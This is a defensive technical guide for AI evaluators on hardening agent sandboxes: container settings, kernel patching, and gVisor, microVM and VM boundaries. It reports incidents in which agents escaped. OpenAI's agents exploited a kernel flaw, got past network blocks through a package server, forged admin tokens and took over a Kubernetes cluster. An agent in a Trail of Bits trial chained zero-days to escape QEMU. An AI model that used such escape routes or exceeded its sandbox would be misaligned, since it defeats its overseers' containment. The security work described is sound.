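A test that needs a graphics processor (GPU) adds another privileged component. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the GPU to a container during startup, partly through hooks, which are programs that run on the host at set points. *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a severity of 9.0 to a flaw in these hooks that became public in July 2025. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* traces the flaw to a hook that inherited the image's environment variables (named settings for programs). A harmful image could set one of these variables to make the privileged hook load the attacker's code.

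Wiz, the security firm that found the flaw, pointed out that an attacker on a shared GPU host could steal the data and models of every other customer on that hardware. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. According to SC Media, administrators who could not update could turn off the hook responsible. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) mentions an earlier toolkit vulnerability, CVE-2024-0132, and a bypass that Wiz had described months before, either of which could have allowed a complete takeover of the host.

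Another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, followed in July 2026. It lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected and rates the severity at 8.5. It offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so testers have to install version 1.19.1.

Wiz recommends assuming that a container will have a vulnerability and adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Where GPU tasks still have to run in ordinary containers, as on METR's Hawk, testers should use machines that hold nothing else of value. They should also leave the toolkit off machines without a GPU.

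### Hardening a container, in order

Removing the dangerous settings only returns a container to its defaults, which testers can tighten further. The agent's user account is a sensible place to start, because several later steps achieve much less if the agent runs as root.

Running the agent as a non-root user keeps it from changing files that belong to root, including sensitive ones in /proc. The agent then can't install system packages during the test, so the tester has to install them while building the image. Testers should also set the user themselves instead of leaving it to the image. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes an image that specified a user ID too large for containerd to read. Containerd treated the ID as a name, and the image's list of users could map that name to root. The container then ran as root even where Kubernetes required a non-root user. Containerd 1.7.32,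 2.0.9, 2.2.4 and 2.3.1 fix this.

User namespaces protect the host if the agent becomes root anyway. Rootless mode also runs the daemon and the runtime without root, so many attacks that exploit runtime bugs fail for lack of permission. User namespaces alone would have stopped or limited three of the four runc flaws from 2025 and 2026, which probably makes them the most useful step here for a host that runs strangers' images. They also cause the most trouble, because files in shared directories can appear to belong to the wrong user, and tasks that mount disks or configure networks may fail. On some hosts, rootless mode can leave resource limits or the AppArmor profile inactive, so testers should check both after switching.

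The next step is to drop all capabilities and add back only those that a task demonstrably needs. This removes operations that root can perform in a default container, such as changing a file's owner or sending raw network packets. Package installers and some network scanners then stop working. A coding task seldom needs either once its image is complete, but a hacking exercise may need a scanner.

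The "no new privileges" setting stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a program such as sudo. The Kubernetes equivalent is to disallow privilege escalation, which, according to its documentation, also prevents unprivileged users from switching to a more permissive system-call filter. Without this setting, an agent running as non-root, as in the first step, might find a program in the image that makes it root. The setting breaks tasks that tell the agent to use sudo, so testers have to rewrite them.

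A read-only file system keeps the agent from altering the programs in its image, including any that the scoring code will run later. The agent can still write and run its own programs in any directory that remains writable, so this setting protects the test result more than it protects the host. Many programs fail if they cannot write temporary files, so the tester has to provide a temporary directory and a writable copy of the task's files.

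Limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes protect other runs on the machine. If the limits are too tight, the kernel kills a large compilation and the agent appears to have failed. Testers should record these kills and treat the affected samples as infrastructure faults.

An AppArmor or SELinux profile comes next, mainly because it covers mistakes in the earlier steps. For example, Docker's default AppArmor profile would have blocked the masking flaw by itself. Stricter profiles take more work and can break normal programs. Sarai notes that a custom profile could block access to the console device but might also stop regular containers from working.

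Kubernetes can enforce much of this for a whole group of pods. Its *Pod Security Standards* define three levels. "Privileged" has no restrictions and allows known ways to gain privileges, while "baseline" blocks them. "Restricted" requires a non-root user, a system-call filter and no privilege escalation, and it permits only one added capability, for listening on low-numbered ports. Both stricter levels also limit changes to kernel settings because, according to the standards, some settings can disable security mechanisms or affect every container on the host.

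The restricted level doesn't require a read-only file system or resource limits, so testers have to add those themselves. They can do a trial run in Kubernetes that lists which existing pods would break the rules. In Kubernetes's own example, several of the cluster's system pods fail because they need host directories or privileged mode. The sandboxes should therefore have a separate namespace (in Kubernetes, a named section of the cluster) where the restricted level applies without exceptions.

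### Reviewing a permissive configuration

Suppose an agent must fix a bug in a software project, run the project's tests and use a small database. The benchmark's author wrote the Docker Compose configuration on a laptop and kept adding settings until everything worked. Each setting in this invented example is common.

| Original line | What it weakens | Hardened version | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
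| `privileged: true` | Limits on root and devices, system-call filter, access profile | Delete it | Docker inside the sandbox |
| Docker socket under `volumes` | Nearly everything, through the root daemon | Delete it and start the database as a separate container | Building images during the task |
| Host folder mounted at `/work` | Separation from the host's files | Copy the project into the image and attach a new volume at `/work` for each sample | Seeing edits live on the laptop |
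| `pid: host` | Separate view of processes | Delete it | Monitoring the host from inside |
| `cap_add: [SYS_ADMIN, SYS_PTRACE]` | Limits on root | `cap_drop: [ALL]` | Mounting disks, tracing other users' programs |
| `security_opt` with `seccomp:unconfined` and `apparmor:unconfined` | System-call filter and access profile | `no-new-privileges:true`, with the default filter and profile left on | sudo, a few debuggers |
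| `user: root` | Ordinary file permissions | `user: "1000:1000"` | Installing packages during the task |
| No file system setting | Integrity of the programs in the image | `read_only: true` and a temporary `/tmp` | Programs that write elsewhere |
| No resource limits | Protection for other runs | `mem_limit: 8g`, `cpus: 4`, `pids_limit: 512` | Very large builds |

The original lines overlap, so removing only some of them can make the container look safer than it is. Privileged mode already grants every capability and turns off the filter and the profile. If the author deletes only that line, the container no longer counts as privileged, but it keeps a very broad capability and still runs without either protection. Access to the Docker socket alone would let an agent bypass all the other corrections in the table.

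Some of the hardening does not appear in this file. The tester sets up user namespaces or rootless mode on the daemon, and has to check on the host which versions of runc, containerd and the NVIDIA toolkit it runs and whether AppArmor or SELinux is active. A reviewer who sees only the benchmark's configuration cannot check any of this.

The author should then run a known correct solution in the hardened sandbox. Marchand and colleagues do a similar check for SandboxEscapeBench, giving a model the reference solution to confirm that each task is solvable. If the solution fails, the author can restore only the permission that caused the failure and run it again. If that permission is privileged mode or access to the Docker socket, the author should move the task to a disposable virtual machine.

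## Limiting and patching kernel flaws

Even a correctly configured container relies on the host's kernel to enforce its settings. The kernel stores namespaces, capabilities and access profiles as data in its memory and checks that data whenever a process makes a request. A process that can change the data can therefore bypass the restrictions without finding a gap in the settings.

### From a memory error to root

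The kernel keeps a record of each process's privileges, including its user ID, capabilities and security label. Programs cannot write to kernel memory directly, but the kernel writes there while carrying out their system calls. C, the language of most kernel code, does not check that data fits into the space reserved for it. If a kernel developer forgets to check a length, a process can use a permitted system call with unusual values to make the kernel overwrite whatever lies beyond that space.

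CVE-2026-53362 is a flaw of this kind in the code for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Lee (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-53362, CVE-2026-53366* that the overwrite is only 15 bytes. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), an attacker can extend it to read and write arbitrary kernel memory, then change their process's privileges, bypass SELinux and escape the container.

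All kernel code runs with full privileges in the same memory. An error in any part that a container can reach may therefore undo every other protection, even if that part, like the IPv6 code, has nothing to do with containers.

Other flaws let an attacker change files instead of privileges. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, and gives the same copy to every process that reads the file. Dirty COW (2016) was a timing error. If two operations ran at the right moment, the kernel wrote to the shared copy of a read-only file instead of making a private copy first. In Dirty Pipe (2022), the kernel failed to clear an old marker, so data that a process sent through a pipe (a channel between programs) could end up in a file's cached copy. Either flaw let an ordinary user alter a program that root would later run.

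Page-cache flaws also threaten test results. Containers started from the same image can share cached files, so an agent might alter a program that another container's scoring code relies on. A read-only file system does not prevent this, because the kernel never treats the change as a write to the file.

### The flaws of 2026

Several serious flaws became public during 2026, and many of them were in networking code:

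- Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), from April, had been in the kernel since 2017. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that an ordinary user could change four bytes in the cached copy of any file they could read. A researcher at the security firm Theori found it with the help of AI-assisted analysis. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* puts it in the same family as Dirty Pipe.
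- Dirty Frag, from May, was a group of related page-cache flaws, including one in the code for encrypted network traffic. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003* (2026) lists versions 8, 9 and 10 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) as affected.
- CVE-2026-53362, the IPv6 flaw, followed in July and affects kernels from version 6.1.
- GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), also from July, let any logged-in user become root and escape from a container, according to Krčmář, in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*.
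- OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531), from October, was 13 years old. Gayathri G (2026), in *CVE-2026-64531*, traces it to Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch built into Linux.
- NFS2ROOT, from November, was a 12-year-old memory error, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Linux users beware*, reported.

Using these flaws requires access to the machine, which an agent has from the start. Attackers could exploit another flaw from October over the network. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Anthropic had exploited it to run commands as root on some servers, and that Ubuntu and RHEL still had no fix.

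These flaws are a tiny fraction of the kernel vulnerabilities that receive a CVE. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) counted 481 published in about three and a half weeks and concluded that, in general, none justified an emergency patch, although a few were urgent for particular deployments. A host that runs capable agents is also an unusual deployment. CVE-2026-53362 was published during that period, and agents at OpenAI had already used it to take over a machine by the time Sultan posted his assessment.

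Testers can't realistically judge hundreds of flaws one by one. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060229* (2026) describes a single SUSE kernel update that fixed 203 vulnerabilities, 80% of them rated low. Installing the whole update quickly is simpler and safer.

### From a fix to a rebooted host

A kernel fix goes through several steps before it protects a host. Developers first accept it into the main version of the kernel, known as upstream or mainline. Maintainers then copy it into the older versions they still support, called stable kernels. Each Linux distribution builds its own kernel package with the fix, and the host's administrator installs the package and reboots.

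PwnEscape is a flaw that can let a virtual machine attack its host. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that developers accepted a fix on 8 October 2026 and merged it into the mainline kernel on 14 October, but that some distributions had not yet shipped it. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* lists seven stable kernel versions that received the fix.

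Rebooting, the last step in patching a kernel, is easy to overlook. Installing a kernel package puts the new kernel on the disk, but the old one keeps running until the machine restarts. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, therefore told sites in its August notice on CVE-2026-53362 to check which kernel was running and to reboot after updating. Rebuilding a container's image doesn't update the host's kernel.

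A reboot ends every test on the machine, so testers have a reason to put it off. They can avoid the interruption by sending new runs to freshly started, updated hosts and shutting down the old ones as their runs finish. For long runs, they should set a deadline after which the host restarts anyway.

The kernel's version number may not show whether it contains a fix, because many distributions keep an older version and copy individual fixes into it, which is called backporting. Testers have to compare the running package with the distribution's security notices.

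Backporting can also miss a fix, because kernel developers repair many bugs before anyone knows whether an attacker could use them, and a fix without a CVE looks like routine maintenance. CVE-2026-53362 had a counterpart in the IPv4 code. Developers fixed both flaws at about the same time, but the IPv4 flaw received its own number, CVE-2026-53366, only after a researcher confirmed that it was exploitable. Replying to Lee in *Re: CVE-2026-53362, CVE-2026-53366*, Solar Designer (2026) suggested that distributions doing their own backports check for both fixes. He found both fixes in RHEL 10.

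A scanner that searches for known CVEs could not have reported the IPv4 flaw until it had a CVE number. A distribution that takes complete stable releases would have received the fix even if nobody recognised its importance.

### How often a host is exposed

A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose ten flaws that could let an agent out of a container become public each year, at random times, and each stays open on the host for 26 days. That delay might be 11 days until the distribution ships a fix, plus an average of 15 days until a monthly reboot.

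The ten periods add up to 260 days, but some of them overlap, so the host is exposed for less of the year than that. With random arrivals, the number of flaws open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 × 26/365, or about 0.71. The probability that none is open is e^(−0.71), or about 49%. The host is therefore exposed for the remaining share of the time:

1 − e^(−10×26/365) ≈ 51%

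Shortening the delay to three days reduces this to about 8%. The number of relevant flaws is a guess, so the table also gives the result for twice as many.

| Average delay | Time exposed with 10 flaws a year | Time exposed with 20 flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8% | 15% |
| 11 days | 26% | 45% |
| 26 days | 51% | 76% |

Under these assumptions, only the average delay affects the result, so the delays don't have to be equal. One missed fix can therefore cancel the benefit of fast patching. If each year a tester patches nine flaws in three days each but leaves a tenth open for a year, the host is exposed about 66% of the time.

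The model's most serious omission is zero-days. It counts exposure only from when a flaw becomes public, but Copy Fail had been in the kernel for almost nine years by then and OVSwrap for 13. If exposure includes unreported flaws, a host is probably always exposed to anyone able to find one, however quickly it is patched.

An exploit can also appear before the fix. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* describes one that gave root access through the kernel's networking code. When the exploit became public, the flaw had neither a CVE nor an upstream fix. The security company TuxCare reproduced the exploit on AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

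Flaws also don't arrive independently, because one discovery often leads researchers to look for similar errors nearby, so several may be unpatched at once. The percentages describe how often a known way out exists, but an agent might not escape even then, because not every flaw works on every host and the agent may fail to exploit one that does.

Known flaws are also a risk only while an agent is running, so testers can pause their riskiest runs when a relevant flaw becomes public and resume them on patched hosts. A company running a public service can seldom pause it.

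### What models can do with a known flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 193 concern the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. Its process runs in a restricted sandbox inside a virtual machine, and the agent has to gain enough control of the kernel to read a secret outside the sandbox.

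With a two-hour limit and the main defences switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel tasks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 12, and the other five models solved at most one each. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why the tasks are hard. All processes share the same pool of kernel memory, so an attacker struggles to predict which pieces of data will be adjacent. Many flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control. An exploit that works on one build of the kernel may fail on another, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

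The success rates of 11% and 6% understate the risk to a test environment, because the benchmark credits an agent only if it uses the flaw in the task. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret 210 times, but 90 of those didn't count, often because it used a different flaw. On a real host, any of those flaws would be enough. Some tasks may also be impossible, since OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 in its own tests.

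More time also helps. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Their figures date from May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

SandboxEscapeBench shows a similar change. In the first round, models never solved a task from the two hardest difficulty levels. Mythos Preview later succeeded at these levels, but Marchand and colleagues allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. During development, one model also escaped through a flaw in eBPF, a feature for running small programs inside the kernel, although the team had configured that kernel for a task about a different flaw.

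Both benchmarks count only complete successes. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) inspects the state of Linux and Windows kernels to check for five intermediate steps. Measuring these steps is useful to testers because an agent that can complete most of an exploit may need only a hint, or part of someone else's code, to finish it.

### The kernel exploit of 19 July 2026

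Agents at OpenAI were running ExploitGym tasks when they noticed that the underlying kernel contained CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it to the machine and ran it. The exploit let them escape a container belonging to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, and gave them root access to the worker node, the machine hosting that container. From there they moved into connected systems. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month.

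The agents did not have to discover the flaw or write an exploit from scratch, so their task was probably easier than a typical ExploitGym kernel task. The benchmark's success rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk from an unpatched host once an exploit is public.

Defenders also already knew about the flaw. Red Hat published its warning on 1 July and its first fixed kernel the next day. OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the CVE entry to 4 July, and by 14 July Red Hat had fixes for all its affected products. OpenAI has not said which distribution its hosts used, so it is unclear how long a fix had been available for them. But 19 July was 17 days after Red Hat's first fix, well within the 26-day delay in the calculation above.

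Common ways of ranking vulnerabilities would not have made this one stand out. Its severity score is 7.8 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, 39 days after the agents used it. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* records that listing and an automated estimate of a 1% chance of exploitation. CISA can be much faster. It listed Copy Fail on 1 May, only days after disclosure, according to SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). Even so, testers shouldn't wait for a listing. If a flaw gives root to an ordinary user and their containers can reach the affected code, testers should patch it as though an exploit already exists.

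The exploit also ran from a supporting service's container. Patching only the machines that host sandboxes would leave such a route open. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, almost four hours before the agents became root on the node at 15:59, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI has since required all workloads in that research environment to run in microVMs.

### Leaving less of the kernel within reach

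Until a kernel flaw is patched, testers can try to keep the agent from reaching the faulty code. A seccomp filter does this by blocking certain system calls. Docker's default filter blocks roughly one in seven, but that proportion is a poor guide to how many attacks it stops. Several exploits may depend on a single blocked call, and other flaws can be reached through calls that nearly every program uses.

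The filter can check which system call a process makes and the simple values passed with it, but not data elsewhere in the process's memory. Docker's rule against Copy Fail is practical because few programs need the interface it blocks, whereas blocking ordinary network traffic to avoid the IPv6 flaw would break far more programs.

A stricter filter can allow only the calls that one program needs, and Marchand and colleagues cite research on generating such filters automatically. This suits a database or web server running beside the agent, since the tester can observe what it does, but is less suitable for the agent's own container because the agent's needs are harder to predict.

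Testers can also disable whole kernel features. A good one to disable is the ability of ordinary processes to create user namespaces, because a process that is root inside a user namespace can reach kernel code it otherwise couldn't. Wang and colleagues reran the successful ExploitGym tasks with this feature restricted and with the kernel loaded at a random memory address, which makes its contents harder to locate. Successful kernel exploits fell from 36 to 12 across all models, including from 22 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 12 to 3 for Mythos Preview.

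That is a large reduction, though a third of the exploits still worked. The experiment changed both defences together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Some attacks might also have failed on a second try without any new defence.

Red Hat suggests disabling user namespaces as a stopgap against CVE-2026-53362, since it considers the ability to create network namespaces necessary for the attack. Lee lists user namespaces as a requirement only for the IPv4 version, which is a reason not to treat the stopgap as a substitute for the patch. Disabling user namespaces also breaks rootless containers, which protect the host against many runtime flaws. Red Hat advises anyone who depends on these containers to prioritise the new kernel instead. Docker's default filter already prevents ordinary containers from creating new namespaces, so testers can often keep the agent from using user namespaces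 without disabling them for the whole host.

Unused kernel modules, the optional parts that Linux loads when something needs them, are easier to do without. But an attacker can sometimes reach a feature that nobody on the host uses. Gayathri G points out that an attacker could exploit OVSwrap on a machine with no virtual switch and no Open vSwitch program running. Testers therefore have to block the module from loading. One such restriction may not be enough. Ubuntu's limits on user namespaces could stop one version of the Dirty Frag attack, but another version needed no namespace and used a module that Ubuntu loaded by default.

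Live patching avoids the wait for a reboot by loading a module, supplied by the distribution, that replaces the faulty code while the kernel keeps running. In the earlier example, this could cut the average delay from 26 days to 11 and the share of time exposed from 51% to 26%. However, the module must match the running kernel exactly. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:28748* (2026), for instance, provides a live patch for one flaw in one kernel version. Testers should check that each live patch has loaded. They should also still schedule reboots, because a distribution may not offer live patches for every flaw or kernel.

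## Adding a second boundary with gVisor, microVMs or virtual machines

Fast patching and tight filters leave an agent fewer kernel flaws to use, but in an ordinary container one remaining flaw can be enough to escape. A second boundary puts more software between the agent and the host's kernel that the agent must also defeat. The usual choices are gVisor, a microVM or a full virtual machine. They differ in how much code an agent can still attack, how much computing overhead they add and which tasks they break.

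### One system call through four designs

Suppose again that an agent lists the files in a directory. The listing program makes a system call to read the directory's entries, and each design handles that call differently.

In an ordinary container, system calls that the seccomp filter permits go to the host's kernel, so the agent can attack any kernel code those calls can reach. Programs run at close to full speed, and most Linux software works unchanged.

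*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs 224, plus 52 kinds of device-control request. A tester who gives an agent a general-purpose Linux system therefore can't block many more calls than Docker's default filter does.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, sends the agent's system calls to a substitute kernel called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. The Sentry keeps its own records of the sandbox's files, processes and network connections, and handles most calls itself. When it needs something from the host, it makes one of a limited set of system calls. To escape, the agent first has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry, which is written in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors that affect the Linux kernel. Even then,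 the agent controls only a heavily restricted process and needs a way out of it, such as a host kernel flaw that the permitted calls can reach.

A gVisor sandbox has no guest operating system to boot, so it starts almost as quickly as a container, though each sandbox needs memory for its own Sentry. The main drawback is the extra work on every system call. A long calculation barely slows down, but installing packages or compiling a project with thousands of small files can take noticeably longer. Testers should time a few of their own tasks and adjust the time limits.

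The Sentry also doesn't reproduce everything in Linux. Programs that load kernel modules, run eBPF code or use unusual device controls may fail. A task about exploiting the Linux kernel makes no sense under gVisor, because the agent's system calls go to the Sentry instead of a Linux kernel.

In a microVM, the call goes to a guest kernel, a real Linux kernel that belongs to that virtual machine. If the directory's data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests it from a virtual disk. The processor then pauses the guest and hands control to KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM passes the request to a virtual machine monitor (VMM), a host program that simulates the disk and other devices. The VMM reads the data from a file.

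Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor (VMM) that Amazon built for its cloud services. Kata Containers lets Docker or Kubernetes start containers inside lightweight virtual machines, and it needs a VMM to do so. According to Agache and colleagues, most projects of this type, including Kata, were built on QEMU, a much larger VMM than Firecracker. A tester who chooses Kata should therefore check which VMM it uses.

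An agent that has taken over the guest kernel still has to attack the virtual machine monitor (VMM) or KVM to reach the host. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines, and KVM adds about 120,000 lines to either.

This protection can add little startup time and memory. In Amazon's 2020 measurements, a Firecracker microVM with a minimal guest kernel started running application code in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory overhead. One host could create up to 150 of them per second. At those rates, a thousand sandboxes would take about seven seconds to create and add under 5 GB, not counting the memory the tasks need. The startup delay hardly matters for an agent that works for several minutes, though it does for a cloud service that runs very short jobs. Disk-heavy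 tasks can lose more time because their requests pass through the VMM. The host also has to support KVM, which some rented cloud machines do not.

Firecracker stays small by omitting features. It cannot run Windows without significant changes, boot arbitrary kernels, or give the guest a graphics processor or USB device. It also lacks its parent project's protocol for sharing host directories, so testers have to supply task files on a virtual disk or copy them in over a connection.

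A full virtual machine under QEMU and KVM handles the directory listing in the same way, but QEMU can simulate an entire PC. It runs Windows, old kernels and software that expects unusual hardware, and a tester can assign it a physical graphics processor. Each device the tester enables adds code that the agent can attack. QEMU can need up to 270 system calls, which Agache and colleagues describe as more than any other package on Ubuntu 15.04. A system-call filter around QEMU therefore has to allow many calls, and an agent that takes over the QEMU process can reach a large part of the host's kernel. Conventional virtual machines typically take seconds to start, and each needs memory for a complete operating system.

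Both kinds of virtual machine leave the host's kernel exposed to attack, because KVM is part of that kernel. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor mostly relies on that code. This is a good reason to expect fewer exploitable flaws than with a container. But the research counted known bugs, and an agent may search less familiar parts of KVM for new ones.

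### The Trail of Bits trial

In August 2026, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits asked an agent to escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model that the firm could use before its release. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the target as a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on an AMD development computer running Debian 12, the older of Debian's supported releases. To succeed, the agent had to read a flag file on the host. The engineer started the agent outside the virtual machine, gave it a login to the machine and let it do anything inside.

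The first round lasted about an hour before the host froze. The agent had discovered that the host's kernel contained Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote one, but it locked up the machine instead of taking control. Trail of Bits counts this failed attempt as the first of three escapes because the engineer was sure the agent would have fixed the exploit with more work.

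The engineer then installed the latest Debian 12 kernel. This time the agent attacked libslirp, a library that gives a virtual machine network access. Debian's version contained a known flaw, CVE-2026-9539. The agent combined it with a second bug, which libslirp's developers had fixed without assigning a CVE, to read and write memory on the host and then escape. The engineer had not known what libslirp was, even though the virtual machine depended on it.

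For the third round, the engineer built the latest versions of QEMU and libslirp from source and left out every QEMU feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches. It found a flaw in the host's printing service that let it overwrite files as root, but AppArmor blocked access to the paths it needed. It also noticed that the host's defences against processor flaws were off and tried to read host memory through one of those flaws, but the method was too unreliable.

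The agent then searched the source code for new bugs and combined four flaws into an exploit:

- A flaw in QEMU exposed a protected area of the virtual machine's memory and let the agent run code in a more privileged processor mode inside the guest.
- Two flaws in KVM left outdated entries in the tables that connect the guest's memory to the host's. The agent used them to change memory belonging to QEMU.
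- A flaw in libslirp filled QEMU's memory with recognisable data, which helped the agent find the right place to change.

Three of these were zero-days when the agent found them. Kernel developers had already fixed the fourth, one of the KVM flaws, but had not recognised it as a security problem, so the fix had not reached Debian's kernel. The third round did not test a fully up-to-date host, because the engineer had rebuilt QEMU and libslirp but not the kernel. A current kernel would have broken this exploit, but it might not have stopped an agent that had already found three new flaws in the same software.

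Testers can also learn from the attempts that failed. One previously unknown QEMU flaw could have corrupted the host program's memory, but the agent could not reach it because the virtual machine had no display. The AppArmor profile stopped another attack, on a service unrelated to virtualisation.

Trail of Bits then ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent again froze the machine, using kernel flaws that developers had already fixed upstream, but it did not escape. The firm concludes that Firecracker is a substantially harder target, but says the agent might have succeeded with more time. That conclusion fits Firecracker's much smaller codebase. However, the agent also only froze the machine in the first round against QEMU, and the firm counted that as an escape. If that freeze was a sign that an exploit was close, the freeze under Firecracker could be too.

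Several features of the trial made escape easier than it would be in a well-built test environment. Because the agent started on the host, it could inspect the software it was attacking and carry on when the virtual machine crashed. An agent confined to the guest would have to work out much about that software from inside. Turning off the processor defences gave the agent in the trial another possible way to attack, although none of the four flaws in the final exploit was in the processor. The engineer also restarted the computer whenever it froze, so the agent could try again.

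The trial shows that a capable model can find and combine new flaws in widely used virtualisation software within hours. Testers who use such a model should no longer rely on a standard QEMU virtual machine alone. The trial covered only one model on one developer's machine, so it does not measure how often virtual machines fail.

They should also be careful about automatic restarts. Many test platforms replace a crashed host and rerun its samples, which would give an agent the same repeated attempts that the engineer had. If a host running a capable agent freezes, the tester should stop that agent's runs and find the cause before resuming them.

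### Edera's claim of zero escapes

Edera, a company that sells isolation software for Kubernetes, reports a much better result for its own product. Edera Zones runs each workload in a lightweight virtual machine under the Xen hypervisor, which does not use KVM. According to Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, the product blocked 16 of the 18 attacks in SandboxEscapeBench. Of the other two, the company describes one, a kernel attack, as "mitigated", and the other succeeded.

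In the successful attack, Edera's staff read the host's password file and changed its scheduled jobs through a host directory that the operator had shared with the sandbox. The company argues that its product "isolates the workload, not the configuration that created it". That is reasonable, and every virtual machine has the same limit, but the claim of zero escapes therefore applies only to sandboxes without such a directory.

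The number is also less informative than it sounds. Edera ran 14 of the attacks on a live system and judged the other four from its product's design. Many of the attacks target things that Edera Zones doesn't have, such as runc or a kernel old enough to contain Dirty COW. Knowing that they fail is useful, because models do use them against containers. But an agent in Edera Zones would instead have to attack flaws in Xen or in Edera's own code, and the failed attacks provide little evidence about those.

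A second trial is more relevant to those flaws. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 the product's documentation, root access inside a privileged zone and several days to reach a flag on the host. The model explored Xen's interfaces and wrote its own tools, then reported that none of its attempts had worked. Edera bases its claim on that report. Another model might also still succeed, especially one with more training in finding vulnerabilities.

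An independent team could test the claim by giving several strong models the same time and token budget against Edera Zones, Firecracker and QEMU on similar hosts. The team should use an automatic check to detect whether an agent has read the flag or changed anything on the host, count crashes separately, and publish the logs. It should also test an older version with a known flaw in the hypervisor or in Edera's code. If the agents cannot escape from that version either, their failure against the current one is weak evidence that it is secure. Until someone does this, testers can treat Edera's result as evidence that a separate kernel stops known container attacks, but not as an escape rate.

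### When two layers fail together

A second boundary adds protection only if getting through the first doesn't also get an agent through the second. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of escaping a container and, once out, a 10% chance of escaping the virtual machine around it. Its chance of escaping both is 1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent finds a single weakness that bypasses both, such as an administrator's password. If c is the chance of that shared weakness, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of breaking each layer without it, the total is:

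c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

Making the virtual machine ten times harder to escape lowers the total only to about 5.1%, while halving the chance of the shared weakness lowers it to about 3.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a tester who already has two reasonable boundaries should look for what they have in common before switching to a stronger one.

The kernel is the easiest shared weakness to miss. When one container runs inside another, both use the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat both layers.

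A virtual machine has its own kernel, but that kernel may have the same flaw as the host's. An agent could exploit that flaw to become root in the guest, escape into the QEMU process through a second flaw, and then exploit the first again to become root on the host. Testers therefore have to patch both kernels. Updating only the guest kernel doesn't patch KVM or the VMM.

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 shows how an agent can use a shared service to get past several layers of isolation. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access to the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night. The company's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet, but it then got through by exploiting Artifactory, the package server.

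Artifactory was available from inside the sandbox and could connect to outside systems. The agent could therefore get out through Artifactory without breaking the network controls directly or finding a flaw in the hypervisor, and a stronger hypervisor would not have closed that route.

Credentials can have the same effect. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material for signing access tokens that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory, and from there gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster. They then created a privileged pod with the host's files attached, so the isolation around their original sandbox no longer mattered.

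OpenAI's switch to microVMs on 20 July would probably not have been enough on its own, because the previous day's kernel exploit ran from Artifactory's container, not from an agent's sandbox. OpenAI also initially blocked all outbound network access, cut the research environment off from Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from the environment completely, which closed that route.

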